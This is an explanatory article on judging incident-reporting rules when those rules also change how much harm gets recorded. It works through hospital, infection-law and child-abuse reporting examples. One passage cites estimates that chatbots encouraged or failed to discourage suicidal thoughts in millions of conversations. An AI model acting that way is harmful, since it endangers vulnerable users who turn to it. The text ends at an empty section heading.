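# Evaluating AI regulations when the regulations themselves change what gets reported

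## Why can recorded incidents rise while harm falls?

Incident-reporting rules require people who learn of a harm to report it to an authority. Hospitals report medication errors and falls, employers report injuries, doctors and teachers report suspected child abuse, and more recently some AI developers have had to report serious failures of their systems. Governments adopt these rules partly to learn what is going wrong and partly in the hope of reducing it. A reporting rule can change how much harm occurs, and it nearly always changes how much of that harm people record, so comparing the number of reports before and after it takes effect is an unreliable way to judge it.

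Suppose 1,000 harmful incidents occur in an industry in the year before a mandate, and 20% of them are officially recorded, which makes 200 records. In the year after, 800 incidents occur and 45% are recorded, which makes 360. Records have risen by 80%, while harmful incidents have fallen by 20%. A legislator who saw only the number of records each year would probably conclude that the mandate had failed.

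### The identity behind the count

The arithmetic of the example holds for any reporting system:

R = E × h × p

The recorded count, R, is the number of incidents officially recorded in a period. Exposure, E, is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as patient-days, hours worked or miles driven. The harm rate, h, is the number of true harmful incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone records them. The reporting probability, p, is the chance that a true incident is recorded.

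Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so that a change in the count splits into parts:

change in ln R = change in ln E + change in ln h + change in ln p

If the industry in the example was equally active in both years, the exposure term is zero, which leaves 0.588 = −0.223 + 0.811. The 0.811 is the detection effect, the part of the change that comes from fuller reporting. The −0.223 is the fall in the harm rate, and the mandate's real effect is whatever part of that fall it caused. Very little extra reporting is enough to hide a fall of this size. Once harm has fallen by a fifth, any reporting probability above 25% pushes the count above its old level.

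The number of recorded incidents alone doesn't show how many incidents occurred or what share of them were reported. Two hundred records could come from 1,000 incidents reported at 20%, 400 at 50%, or 250 at 80%. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), a study of the problems that residents report to their city, contains a formal proof. If incidents arise at random at a steady rate, the recorded ones follow a Poisson distribution whose only parameter is the true rate multiplied by the probability of a report. More data of the same kind give a more precise estimate of that product but don't help separate the two factors.

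### A real case: burglary in Portland

In the summer of 1973 the police department of Portland, Oregon, began an anti-burglary programme. Civilian staff went door to door in districts with many burglaries, supplied engravers for marking property, gave out front-door stickers and told residents what to do if they saw anything suspicious. Judged by police figures, the programme looked like a failure. *Neighborhood-Based Antiburglary Strategies* (Schneider, 1986) reports that recorded burglaries rose from 68.6 per 1,000 households in early 1971 to more than 90 by the winter of 1973–74.

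Two household surveys, which asked people whether they had suffered a burglary and whether they had told the police, suggested instead that burglary had fallen. The first analysis of them, Schneider's *Crime and Victimization in Portland* (1975), estimated the true rate at 151 per 1,000 households in 1971–72 and 127 in 1973–74. The share of burglaries that victims reported rose from 50% to 71%.

These numbers allow a check on the identity. The second survey implies about 18,400 burglaries in its twelve months, and 71% of that is roughly 13,060. The police recorded 13,195 over the same months. That is a closer match than a survey with only some 250 burglaries in it had any right to produce, and part of it is surely luck. (The 1986 chapter gives the later reporting share as 65%, which in the 1975 report is the lower confidence limit. At 65% the recorded rate would still have risen, by 9%.)

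The surveys served as an independent outcome, meaning a measure of the same harm that does not depend on the reporting channel the programme altered. They are fairly strong evidence that burglary fell while recorded burglaries rose. They are weaker evidence that the programme caused the fall, since Schneider had no comparable city without such a programme.

### What the reporting probability contains

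The number p covers a sequence of steps. People have to notice the harm, attribute it to the right sort of cause (as when a nurse suspects the drug and not the illness), record it, and report it to the authority, which then has to accept that it meets the definition. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) breaks the detection of disease into much the same steps in its 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, treat the steps for workplace injuries as a series of filters, each of which loses some cases, and note that workers often risk adverse consequences by trying to get a case through.

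An incident is recorded only if it passes every filter, so p, the share of incidents recorded, is the product of the pass rates, each measured among the incidents that passed the previous step. Small improvements therefore compound. Raising the pass rate at each of five steps from 80% to 90% raises p from 33% to 59%, so the recorded count rises by 80% even if harm does not change.

Reporting and recording can also change separately. Levitt (1998), in *Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, found that American victims' willingness to report crimes had changed little since 1973, while the gap between the crimes victims said they had reported and the crimes police recorded had steadily narrowed. Levitt also estimated that each additional police officer was associated with about five more recorded index crimes (the serious offences in the national statistics) that would previously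 have gone unreported, a bias he judged relatively small. A detection effect can therefore be small, and its size needs to be measured in each case.

When Orlando Wilson reorganised Chicago's police, recorded petty larcenies rose sharply. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969), an essay on judging social programmes, explains that Wilson had predicted the rise because better record-keeping was part of the reform. Recorded homicides hardly changed. Homicide is an anchor outcome, a harm so severe that it almost always enters the record. Its steady count makes a sudden crime wave an unlikely explanation for the rise in recorded larcenies.

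The identity holds only if every record is a true incident. If an authority also accepts mistaken reports, the count includes errors, and a mandate that makes people report on slight suspicion can increase those errors faster than anything else. The CDC guidelines therefore recommend estimating both the share of true cases that the system detects and the share of reported cases that are true.

### Four reasons a count moves

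A change in exposure, the harm rate, the reporting probability or which events people must report can change the number of recorded incidents. Any one of these changes could have raised the imaginary industry's count from 200 to 360.

| What changed | How | True harms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 80% more activity, equally dangerous | 1,000 → 1,800 |
| Harm rate | Same activity, 80% more dangerous | 1,000 → 1,800 |
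| Reporting probability | From 20% to 36% | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Definition | The rule now covers 800 further events a year that were already happening | Unchanged |

Exposure matters most where use of a technology is growing fast. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. The absolute numbers are rough because they extend figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the paper's model gives only a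 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell.

Dividing incidents by exposure corrects for growth, provided the rule doesn't distort the measure of exposure. Campbell describes how a crackdown on speeding would distort it. Statisticians estimated miles driven from fuel use, assuming a fixed number of miles per gallon. Slower cars burn less fuel per mile, so the crackdown would lower the estimate of miles driven and make deaths per mile appear to rise.

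Definition changes are easier to spot, because somebody has to enact them, but they can affect the count more than everything else combined. New York State widened its legal definition of rape from September 2024. *What's Causing Higher Reported Rape Totals in New York City?*, by the crime analyst Jeff Asher, compares this with the FBI's wider definition of 2013, after which the number of rapes reported by police nationwide rose greatly. Under a new definition, h is the rate of a different thing, and the old and new counts are comparable only if someone still counts the old category separately within the new data.

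### Counts that fall while harm does not

The same error can occur in reverse, when recorded incidents fall but harm does not. If a regulator starts fining companies for each incident they report, the probability that a harm is reported might drop from 45% to 30%. A thousand harms would then produce 300 records instead of 450, and the regulator could announce a one-third improvement. Narrowing the definition of an incident has the same effect, even if nobody conceals anything.

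Publishing a statistic can be enough to change how it is recorded. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974), a study of political pressure and crime reporting, argues that police statistics are affected by how people use them. Campbell had already warned that once officials use a record as a public indicator, politically motivated changes in record-keeping will follow. US workplace injury and illness rates dropped dramatically in the 1990s, but Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argue in *Wounding the Messenger* that insecure jobs, falling wages and a growing population of vulnerable immigrant workers probably helped create the apparent trend by keeping people from reporting. The official figures cannot show how much of the drop was real.

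### Why the two standard designs do not settle it

Evaluators seldom rely on a before-and-after comparison alone. Campbell uses Connecticut's crackdown on speeding to illustrate two standard ways to improve on it. Road deaths there fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited his policy with saving 40 lives.

An interrupted time series compares the level and trend of a series before and after a rule takes effect. The 1956 drop in deaths was barely larger than several ordinary swings between 1951 and 1959. Part of the drop was likely anyway, because governments tend to act after exceptionally bad years, which tend to be followed by more normal ones. Still, deaths had been rising unevenly before the crackdown and declined steadily afterwards.

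A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in places without a rule from the change in places with it over the same period. Campbell compared Connecticut with four similar states, which had the same weather and the same improvements in car safety. Traffic deaths fell in those states too, but they fell faster in Connecticut, and he concluded that the crackdown on speeding had some effect.

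Both designs had the advantage in Connecticut that p stayed close to 1, because officials record a road death whether or not the police are writing more speeding tickets. A reporting mandate removes that advantage. In the imaginary industry, p jumps on the day the mandate begins. An interrupted time series would estimate that jump at 80%, and a longer series would only make the estimate more precise. Campbell called this threat "instrumentation", meaning that the measuring instrument changes along with the thing measured. Reviewers of health-care research treat it as a standard defect. Cochrane EPOC's *Suggested risk of bias criteria for EPOC reviews* (2017) tells them to rate an interrupted time series at high risk of bias if the intervention itself was likely to affect data collection, which a reporting mandate is designed to do.

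Adding a comparison group helps less than one might hope. Say that a neighbouring state without the mandate goes from 200 records to 210. Subtraction leaves 150 extra records and removes whatever growth the two states shared. But reporting did not improve next door, so the detection effect is still there, mixed with the real one. (It would cancel only if reporting changed in the same proportion in both places.)

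Schneider faced this choice in Portland and ruled out police statistics for both designs. Participating households had about 32% fewer burglaries than the others, but reported at least 80% of them, compared with 65% for households with no involvement. Comparing the groups using police records would therefore have shown a difference of only roughly 16%. Newer statistical work has not solved this problem. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024), which extends a method related to difference-in-differences to data in which people conceal their behaviour, derives upper and lower bounds on a policy's effect instead of a single estimate.

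### Finding cases and preventing them

Whether a higher count is bad news depends on what the rule is for. A speeding crackdown is meant to prevent harm, so it succeeds if h falls, but a disease-notification rule is meant first to find cases, so it succeeds if p rises, and its designers should then expect more records. England's National Health Service, for example, has an official indicator, NHS Digital's *Patient safety incidents reported (formerly indicators 5a, 5b and 5.4) (NHSOF 5.6)*, whose stated aim is for reporting to increase as a culture of reporting spreads.

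Readers of the numbers do not always share that understanding. NHS staff reported 8.9% more incidents in the six months to September 2013 than in the same period a year earlier, and the *Daily Mail* reported that the number of patients wrongly diagnosed or given the wrong drugs had jumped. Full Fact's *NHS safety* pointed out that the rise could equally have come from staff being more likely to report an incident. Vincent (2007), in *Incident reporting and patient safety*, goes further and calls hospitals' monthly incident counts "largely uninformative, except as an index of the staff's willingness to report". He argues that a report is valuable for the story it contains, which a clinician can interpret, and that harm should be measured through systematic data collection.

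Vincent's position can lead people to treat any change as good news, with a rising count as proof of a healthy culture and a falling count as proof of safer care. A rule meant to find more cases would raise the count if it worked, but so would worsening harm. According to the summary of *Can patient safety incident reports be used to compare hospital safety?* (Howell, Burns and Bouras, 2015), numerous reports may indicate many errors or a robust safety culture. Evaluating a rule therefore requires an estimate of p, even if the rule is meant only to find cases.

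Most mandates are meant first to find incidents and then to prevent more of them. An authority investigates the incidents it finds and orders changes that should prevent others. If this works, the count rises at first and falls later. The later fall needs as much scrutiny as the early rise, because the count also falls when people stop filing reports after never hearing back.

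## How have evaluators of hospital reporting rules told better detection from more harm?

Doctors and nurses write notes on every patient whether or not anyone files an incident report, and these notes record much of the harm that occurs in hospitals. Researchers can count the harm in the notes and compare the total with the reports, which is a fairly direct way to measure the reporting probability, p.

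### Counting the harm a second time

A widely used method is the Global Trigger Tool, a structured search of medical records. Reading every record closely would take too long, so reviewers first scan for triggers, which are entries that often accompany harm, such as an order for an opioid antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. A trigger alone doesn't establish harm, so reviewers who find one read the record in more depth and decide whether medical care injured the patient. The protocol calls for two reviewers and a physician to confirm their findings. Hospitals can then track the rate of adverse events (injuries from care) over time, per 1,000 patient-days or per 100 admissions.

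Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting*, reviewed 14 studies that compared the tool's findings with incident reports from the same hospitals. Reviewers in those studies examined 22,589 records from 107 institutions and found 7,166 adverse events. On average across the studies, the incident reporting systems contained 7.0% of the events. Without one study of psychiatric wards, where the share was 37.4%, the average is 4.7%.

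When p is this low, the recorded count can rise a lot without any change in harm. A rule that raised p from 7% to 14% would double the count and still leave 86% of the harm unrecorded. Hibbert and colleagues describe a hospital whose doctors generally did not use the reporting system. After a series of small changes to encourage reports of diagnostic errors in children, the number of these reports went from none to 44 in six months. Presumably nobody there thought that misdiagnosis had suddenly become more common.

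The trigger tool is an imperfect yardstick, though. Reviewers have to use judgement, especially about minor harm, and only one of the 14 research teams published a measure of how well its reviewers agreed. Its two primary reviewers scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers also miss things. Three teams checked how many of the staff's own incident reports the record search had failed to find, and the answers were 2 of 4, 2 of 11 and 19 of 21. So the 7% describes harm that leaves a trace in the notes, and staff may report other kinds of harm more or less often. (Capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists, is one way to use both sources.)

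*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports a similar answer from a national random sample. The office's auditors sampled 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Coders looked for diagnoses that were absent on admission, nurses applied a modified trigger tool, and a readmission within 30 days also counted as a flag. Physicians read the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harmful events. The hospitals answered questions about 293 of these, and staff had entered 40 (14%) in an incident reporting system.

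Even among the worst events, those that ended in permanent disability or death, staff had reported only 2 of 18. Officials record nearly every death, but somebody has to judge that medical care caused it before it counts as an incident, and a patient who dies of septic shock after catching an infection in hospital can easily be recorded as having died of an infection. Death therefore works as an anchor outcome only if evaluators count all deaths, rather than just those that staff attributed to care.

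The auditors also asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported events. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought that staff had not seen the event as reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a familiar side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. The Office of Inspector General calculated that if staff had filed the reports they normally file, 38% of events would have been reported instead of 14%. Enforcing a duty that staff already understood could therefore have nearly tripled the number of reported events, and explaining what counts as harm could have raised it further.

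The HHS Office of Inspector General repeated the exercise with a later sample in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). The trade publication TechTarget gave the uncaptured share as 49% and interpreted the drop from 86% as an improvement. It may well be one, but part of the drop could come from a change in what the auditors counted as captured. This time they counted events in "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", whereas the earlier figure was for incident reporting systems, although they had also accepted some specialised logs.

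An event reported inside a hospital also doesn't always reach an outside authority. A companion memo, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, checked whether 94 captured events had done so. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs Medicare.) Federal or state rules required hospitals to pass on 15 of them, and they had passed on 5. Fifteen events are too few for a precise estimate, but if hospitals capture half of the events they must report and pass on a third of those, the authorities learn of about one in six.

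### Hospitals that look harder find more

Reading records works for harm that someone has already diagnosed. But some harms are found only when a doctor orders a test, so a hospital that tests more will appear more dangerous. This error is called surveillance bias.

The standard example is venous thromboembolism, a blood clot that forms in a deep vein, often in the leg, and can travel to the lungs. Doctors usually need a scan to confirm one. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) asked whether American hospitals' clot rates after surgery measured safety. At the time, the rates were already public and payment programmes were about to use them.

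If recorded clot rates reflected quality of care, hospitals that gave preventive treatment more reliably should have had fewer recorded clots. Across 2,838 hospitals, more reliable treatment was weakly associated with more recorded clots. Bilimoria and colleagues also scored hospitals on size, accreditations and participation in quality programmes. The highest-scoring quarter of hospitals gave preventive treatment to 95.5% of eligible patients, compared with 93.3% in the lowest-scoring quarter, but recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8.

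They then used Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients to count scans, and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. The group that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 167 scans and 13.5 clots in the group that scanned most. The clot rates are adjusted for differences in patients' risk.

Adjusting for the scan rate works only if hospitals scan at different rates out of habit or policy. Suppose two hospitals scan every patient with a swollen leg and nobody else, and patients at one of them develop twice as many clots. That hospital will do about twice as many scans, so a statistician who adjusts for the scan rate will remove a real difference in harm. Scanning affects how many clots are recorded, but it also depends on how many patients truly have clots, and the scan rate doesn't separate these two effects.

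Dividing clots by scans is misleading for a different reason. The hospitals that scanned least found about 156 clots per 1,000 scans, compared with about 81 at the hospitals that scanned most, which makes the hospitals that scanned most look almost twice as safe. The more likely explanation is that their additional scans went to patients with milder symptoms or none, who were less likely to have a clot.

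Hospitals with sicker patients might both scan more and have more clots, which could explain the link between the two. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, partly tested this explanation by using clinical data and adjusting for patients' risk in more detail. The scan rate was still the dominant influence on a hospital's clot rate, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with it. Sicker patients are therefore probably not the main explanation, although the analysis could not rule out that true clots were prompting some of the scans. Hospitals could remove that possibility only by scanning the same kinds of patients under a fixed protocol, which would make p similar everywhere but require many medically unnecessary scans.

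### When testing rises and infections fall

The accounting identity gives a firmer answer when detection and the count move in opposite directions. If the recorded count per unit of exposure falls while p rises, the harm rate must have fallen, and by more than the count did.

*Nudge to better care* (Salm, Schwab and colleagues, 2018) compared 90 German intensive care units in 2006 and 2015. Central-line bloodstream infections can occur when bacteria enter along a central line, a catheter that runs into a large vein near the heart. Laboratories confirm these infections by growing bacteria from a blood sample (a blood culture). The median number of blood cultures rose from 57.8 to 128.2 per 1,000 patient-days, while the median infection rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

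They also modelled all 639 units that had supplied data in either year. Before adjustment, infection rates were 17% lower in 2015, but the margin of error included no change. After adjustment for testing and other differences between units, rates were 26% lower, and the margin excluded no change. Adjusting for additional testing should make a real fall look bigger, as it did here.

p may not have doubled even though testing more than doubled. In 2007, Germany began requiring hospitals to take at least two sets of cultures to bill for a case of sepsis, and many of the additional tests may have gone to patients whom doctors would have tested anyway. Units that took more than 250 cultures per 1,000 patient-days recorded 50% more infections than those that took 50 to 99, but the differences between these extremes could have been due to chance. The argument requires only that p did not fall, and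 a fall would be surprising when testing had doubled.

Salm and colleagues also had to account for a change in definition. Until 2011, a single positive culture of coagulase-negative staphylococci, a common group of skin bacteria, could count as an infection if the doctor also began treatment. After that, the definition required two positive cultures. They excluded every infection with these bacteria from both years, which left them with less data but kept the comparison fair.

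Replacing a reporting system creates the same difficulty in every category at once. Staff in England and Wales filed more than 2.4 million reports between July 2021 and June 2022 in a national system that has since closed. If its replacement sorts incidents differently, analysts can't treat a jump or drop between the old and new figures as a change in harm unless staff used both systems in parallel for a time or the old reports can be recoded.

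### State laws on infection reporting

In 2003, no US state required hospitals to publish their central-line infections. Some did by 2006, and more did by 2009. Because states acted at different times or not at all, researchers could compare states that had the requirement with states that didn't, but they reached conflicting conclusions.

Pakyz and Edmond (2013), in *Influence of State Laws Mandating Reporting of Healthcare-Associated Infections*, compared 159 academic hospitals at one point in time, 34 of them in states without a reporting law. They found no difference in the ratio of recorded to expected infections between hospitals in states with and without laws, and suggested that other prevention campaigns may have diluted any effect.

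A comparison like this, made at a single point in time, is weak evidence either way. States with high infection rates may have been the first to pass reporting laws. A null result could also occur if infections really fell but fuller reporting offset the drop in the recorded rates.

Liu, Herzig and colleagues (2016) used monthly data from 475 adult intensive care units, covering 2006 to 2012, and adjusted for the national trend (*Impact of State Reporting Laws on Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection Rates*). Units in states with reporting laws had infection rates 34% lower than units in other states. The gap opened about six months before a law took effect and lasted more than six and a half years afterward. They concluded that the laws had improved care, probably by changing how hospitals used central lines or by increasing resources for infection control.

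The early start may reflect hospitals improving their practice to prepare for publicity. It is also possible that legislators acted in states where rates were already falling faster than elsewhere, or that hospitals prepared partly by applying the definition of an infection more strictly.

The outcome measure is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues used infections that hospitals report to the National Healthcare Safety Network, the CDC's surveillance system. Many states use the same network for public reporting, so the laws changed what a hospital stood to lose by recording an infection there. If p, the share of infections recorded, had dropped from 90% to 59%, the recorded rate would have fallen by 34% with no change in harm. A reporting law does not necessarily raise p, because the obligation to report pushes it up but the prospect of ranking last in a public table pushes it down.

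*State-Mandated Hospital Infection Reporting* (2015) avoided this problem by measuring children's infections with discharge records that hospitals produce for billing. It covers 4.7 million discharges between 2000 and 2009. The infection rate fell by 90% in states with public reporting by 2006, by 74% in states that introduced it between 2006 and 2009, and by 88% in states that never introduced it. The similar fall in states without public reporting removed the apparent effect an evaluator would have found by looking only at the first group.

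Recorded infections fell by nearly nine tenths everywhere, even in states where no law applied. The fall is so steep that some of it may reflect changes in how hospitals coded infections. If coding changed equally in all the states, the comparison between them still holds. If it changed more in one group of states than in the other, the comparison may overstate or understate the laws' effect.

Some evaluators have examined staff practices as well as infections. Zachariah, Reagan and colleagues (2014), in *The Association of State Legal Mandates for Data Submission*, found that newborn intensive care units in states with mandates were more likely to follow prevention practices at least 95% of the time, although this advantage faded the longer a mandate had been in place. Infection rates were lower in states with mandates among babies of 750 grams or less (2.4 against 5.7 per 1,000 catheter-days),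 but not in the other weight groups. Better practice is a reason to expect less harm and gives some support to the explanation that Liu and colleagues favoured, but it is far from demonstrating a one-third fall.

From 2006, German units that cared for babies under 1,500 grams had to join the national infection surveillance system to receive payment, and the number taking part rose from 49 to 152 in a year. The results were not made public, and only the head of each department saw its own. *The step from a voluntary to a mandatory national nosocomial infection surveillance* (Schwab, Gastmeier and colleagues, 2012) compared 95 of the new units with 26 that had volunteered years earlier. Bloodstream infections fell by 22% in the volunteer units and by 19% in the new ones between their first and third years of participation.

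Schwab and colleagues inferred that reluctant new units could record infections, and use the results, as well as the volunteers could. Infection rates fell similarly in both groups, which is encouraging, but every unit in the analysis was under surveillance, so advances in neonatal care could have produced both falls. The evidence on recording is shakier. The two groups had similar infection rates in 2007, but by then the volunteers had had several years to bring theirs down from 7.7 per 1,000 patient-days, whereas the new units had started at 4.9. The new units may have had healthier babies, who were slightly heavier on average, or their staff may have missed some infections, but nobody audited the records to check.

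### Refusing to pay for infections

In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra for treating certain complications it considered preventable, including two kinds of catheter infection. This was a payment rule and not a reporting rule, but evaluators faced the same question because it gave hospitals a financial reason to record fewer infections.

A study based on bills, the easiest data to use, would have measured harm with records that the policy gave hospitals a reason to distort. Medicare identified the infections from billing codes, so a hospital could escape the penalty by preventing an infection, by leaving its code off the bill or by coding it as present when the patient arrived. All three reduce the number of penalised codes, but only the first helps a patient.

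*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) used infection surveillance data to evaluate Medicare's nonpayment policy. Infection-control staff identify these cases from clinical and laboratory evidence, and Medicare did not base payments on their findings. The study used an interrupted time series and compared changes in the two targeted infections with changes in infections the policy did not cover. Infection rates were already falling before the policy, which had no measurable effect on either targeted infection.

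Surveillance data were not completely independent of the policy. Salm and colleagues note that American hospitals took fewer blood cultures between 2008 and 2010, and an infection that nobody tests for appears in neither surveillance data nor billing records. But less testing would have made the policy look successful, and Lee and colleagues found no effect. Because the likely bias was towards finding a benefit, their null result is fairly robust.

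The same data can therefore be an independent outcome for one rule but not for another, depending on whether the rule gives anyone a new reason to record those data differently.

| Study | Rule | Outcome data | Did the rule change incentives to record there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakyz and Edmond | State reporting laws | Publicly reported infection ratios | Yes | No difference |
| Liu and colleagues | State reporting laws | Infection surveillance | Yes | 34% lower |
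| *State-Mandated Hospital Infection Reporting* | State reporting laws | Billing records | Not directly | No benefit |
| Lee and colleagues | Medicare non-payment | Infection surveillance | Not directly | No effect |

Both studies in which the rule barely changed the incentives to record found no benefit. The only large benefit comes from data that the law could distort. Four studies of different patients and periods can't settle the question, and the billing records have their own faults, but the pattern is a reason to discount the 34% figure.

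### Auditing reports against discharge codes

Billing codes can also reveal incidents that a hospital should have reported but did not. In 1998, New York State redesigned its mandatory system for reporting adverse events. In the first full year, reporting varied widely between regions and hospitals, and differences in the hospitals or their patients did not explain the variation. In early 2001, the state ordered every hospital to search its previous two years for unreported events and promised not to penalize hospitals for those they submitted within a set period.

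*Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* describes how one hospital searched its discharge records for events it should have reported to the state. The 2002 study matched the state's categories of reportable event to combinations of diagnosis and procedure codes, then used those codes to screen more than 60,000 discharges, flagging 5,500 records. In 560 reviews, staff found 187 events (33.4%) that the hospital should have reported in the category under review, and another 26 that belonged in a different category.

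The hospital had already reported 211 of the events through its normal process, so the search roughly doubled the total by finding 213 more. This means that p, the share of events reported, had been at most about 50%. It was probably lower, since most of the flagged records were never reviewed and some harm never produces a code that would reveal it. But applying the 33.4% rate to all 5,500 flagged records would overestimate the number of events, because the screen was meant to direct reviewers to the records most likely to contain one.

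An audit like this takes much less work than a full review of medical records, and it measures compliance with the legal definition rather than with a researcher's idea of harm. It also changes the reporting data it checks. When a hospital files two years of missing reports in a few weeks, the count by submission date spikes, and if the hospital then improves its routine detection, as this one set out to do, p rises for every later year. An evaluator needs the date of each event as well as the date of its report, and a marker for reports that came from the audit.

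### Are hospitals that report more incidents safer?

Many people who work on patient safety see a high reporting rate as a good sign. They argue that staff who trust their managers report more, and that this trust also helps a hospital learn from its errors and prevent new ones. If they are right, hospitals with a high p in the identity should have a low h.

The blood-clot studies offer some support. Hospitals with more accreditations and quality programmes gave preventive treatment slightly more often and recorded more clots, and Ju and colleagues suggest that a high clot rate may be a sign of vigilant, high-quality care. But the difference in preventive treatment was about two percentage points, and nobody measured whether these hospitals had fewer true clots. The studies establish only that a high recorded rate need not mean dangerous care, which is often confused with the stronger claim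 that it means safe care.

Testing whether hospitals that report more incidents are safer requires a measure of harm from outside the reporting system. Howell and colleagues analysed English incident reports and found no significant association between hospitals' reporting rates and either mortality or patient satisfaction. Most incidents are not fatal, so the mortality comparison could have missed a modest safety advantage at high-reporting hospitals, though a large one might have been expected to show.

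A better test would be to run the trigger tool in many hospitals, with the same definitions and reviewer training, and check whether the hospitals with more reports had less harm in their records. The 14 studies that Hibbert and colleagues collected can't be used for this. Six covered only one hospital each, definitions of an adverse event differed across the studies, and rates ranged from 7 to 203 events per 100 admissions, partly because some teams studied general wards and others intensive care.

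The reporting rate alone is a poor basis for ranking hospitals, whether a high rate is counted as good or bad. Hibbert and colleagues reject it as a measure of safety. They also caution hospitals against campaigns for more reports, because health systems already put too much into collecting reports and too little into analysing them and acting on the findings. A regulator who rewarded high reporting would soon get more reports, most easily of minor incidents that staff risk nothing by admitting. An unusually low rate is still worth following up, because an auditor can check a random sample of the hospital's patient notes to find out whether it has few incidents or reports few of them.

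## How have evaluators of child-abuse reporting laws told new cases found from new abuse?

Child abuse seldom leaves a record unless somebody reports it, whereas harm to a hospital patient usually appears in the medical notes either way. Abuse mostly happens in private, many victims tell nobody for years, and most sexual abuse leaves no physical evidence. Evaluators of child-abuse reporting laws have therefore had to start from child protection agencies' files, which contain only reported cases, and look elsewhere for clues about unreported ones.

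These laws require certain people, usually teachers, doctors, nurses and police officers, to report known or suspected child abuse to the authorities. American states passed the first ones in the 1960s. The laws' main purpose is to uncover hidden cases, so a law that works should raise the reporting probability, p, and therefore the number of records.

### From report to substantiated case

*The link between hearing impairment and child maltreatment among Aboriginal children*, a study from Australia's Northern Territory, describes the usual stages of handling a report. The agency logs every report of suspected abuse as a notification. If the report is consistent with maltreatment, staff investigate. They substantiate the case if they find good grounds to think the child has suffered, is suffering or will probably suffer abuse, neglect or other harm. Substantiation is thus an official judgement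 that the evidence supports a report, and in some places it can cover harm that is only expected.

Cases drop out at every stage, and many drop out before the first. *Lessons learned from child sexual abuse research* cites a research review that found only about half of victims had told anyone about the abuse.

Substantiated cases are closer than raw reports to the true incidents that the accounting identity assumes, because investigators reject some mistaken reports. But investigators also fail to substantiate some true cases, because a child will not talk or they cannot find enough evidence, so an unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false.

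### Western Australia's new duty

Western Australia had no mandatory reporting law until 1 January 2009, when it began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report child sexual abuse if they believed on reasonable grounds that it had occurred or was occurring. In *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification*, Mathews, Lee and Norman (2016) followed reports by these professions for three years before the change and four years after it.

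| Annual average | 2006–2008 | 2009–2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 | 1,786 |
| Investigated reports | 451 | 1,363 | 912 |
| Substantiated cases | 160 | 327 | 167 |

Reports rose 3.7-fold and substantiated cases doubled. Mathews and colleagues concluded that the state was identifying twice as many sexually abused children.

The average yield, meaning the share of all reports that end in substantiation, falls whenever the additional reports are substantiated less often than the old ones. This happens even if the agency still finds every child it would have found before and many others. The fall from 24% to 13% in the same table therefore does not by itself show that the quality of reports collapsed. A state could return to 24% by discouraging teachers from reporting anything doubtful, but it would then find fewer abused children.

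The marginal yield is more informative. It is the number of additional substantiated cases divided by the number of additional reports: 167 out of 1,786, or 9%. That is about one case for every eleven reports, compared with one for every four before the law. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how one weighs finding an abused child whom the agency would otherwise have missed against receiving ten more unsubstantiated reports.

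The 9% figure depends on the assumption that without the law the professions would have kept making about 662 reports a year and the agency would have kept substantiating about 160. That is reasonable, since both numbers had been stable for three years. The figure also depends on the share of reports the agency investigated, because it can't substantiate a report that it doesn't investigate. That share was 68% before the law and 56% after it. It dropped in the first two years and then recovered.

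Mandate Now (2016), which campaigns for reporting laws, summarized the full study and put substantiated cases at about 380 a year in 2011 and 2012. For the four-year average to be 327, the first two years must have averaged about 274. With the summary's figure for the first-year jump in reports, this implies a marginal yield of roughly 7% in the first two years and 11% in the next two. So part of the low yield probably came from the agency's shortage of investigators rather than from teachers reporting trivial suspicions.

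The standard of proof can also affect how many reports are substantiated. Mandate Now notes the study's caveat that substantiation rates vary with the evidence an agency requires, its capacity to investigate, and whether it focuses on existing harm or future risk. An agency that relaxed its standard would substantiate more cases without finding more abuse.

Neither yield measures the harm rate. An increase in abuse is a poor explanation for the additional substantiated cases, because reports rose 2.7-fold in the law's first year and nothing suggests that abuse nearly tripled that year. But something other than the law, such as a scandal in the news, could have made people more willing to report in 2009.

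### Victoria and physical abuse as comparisons

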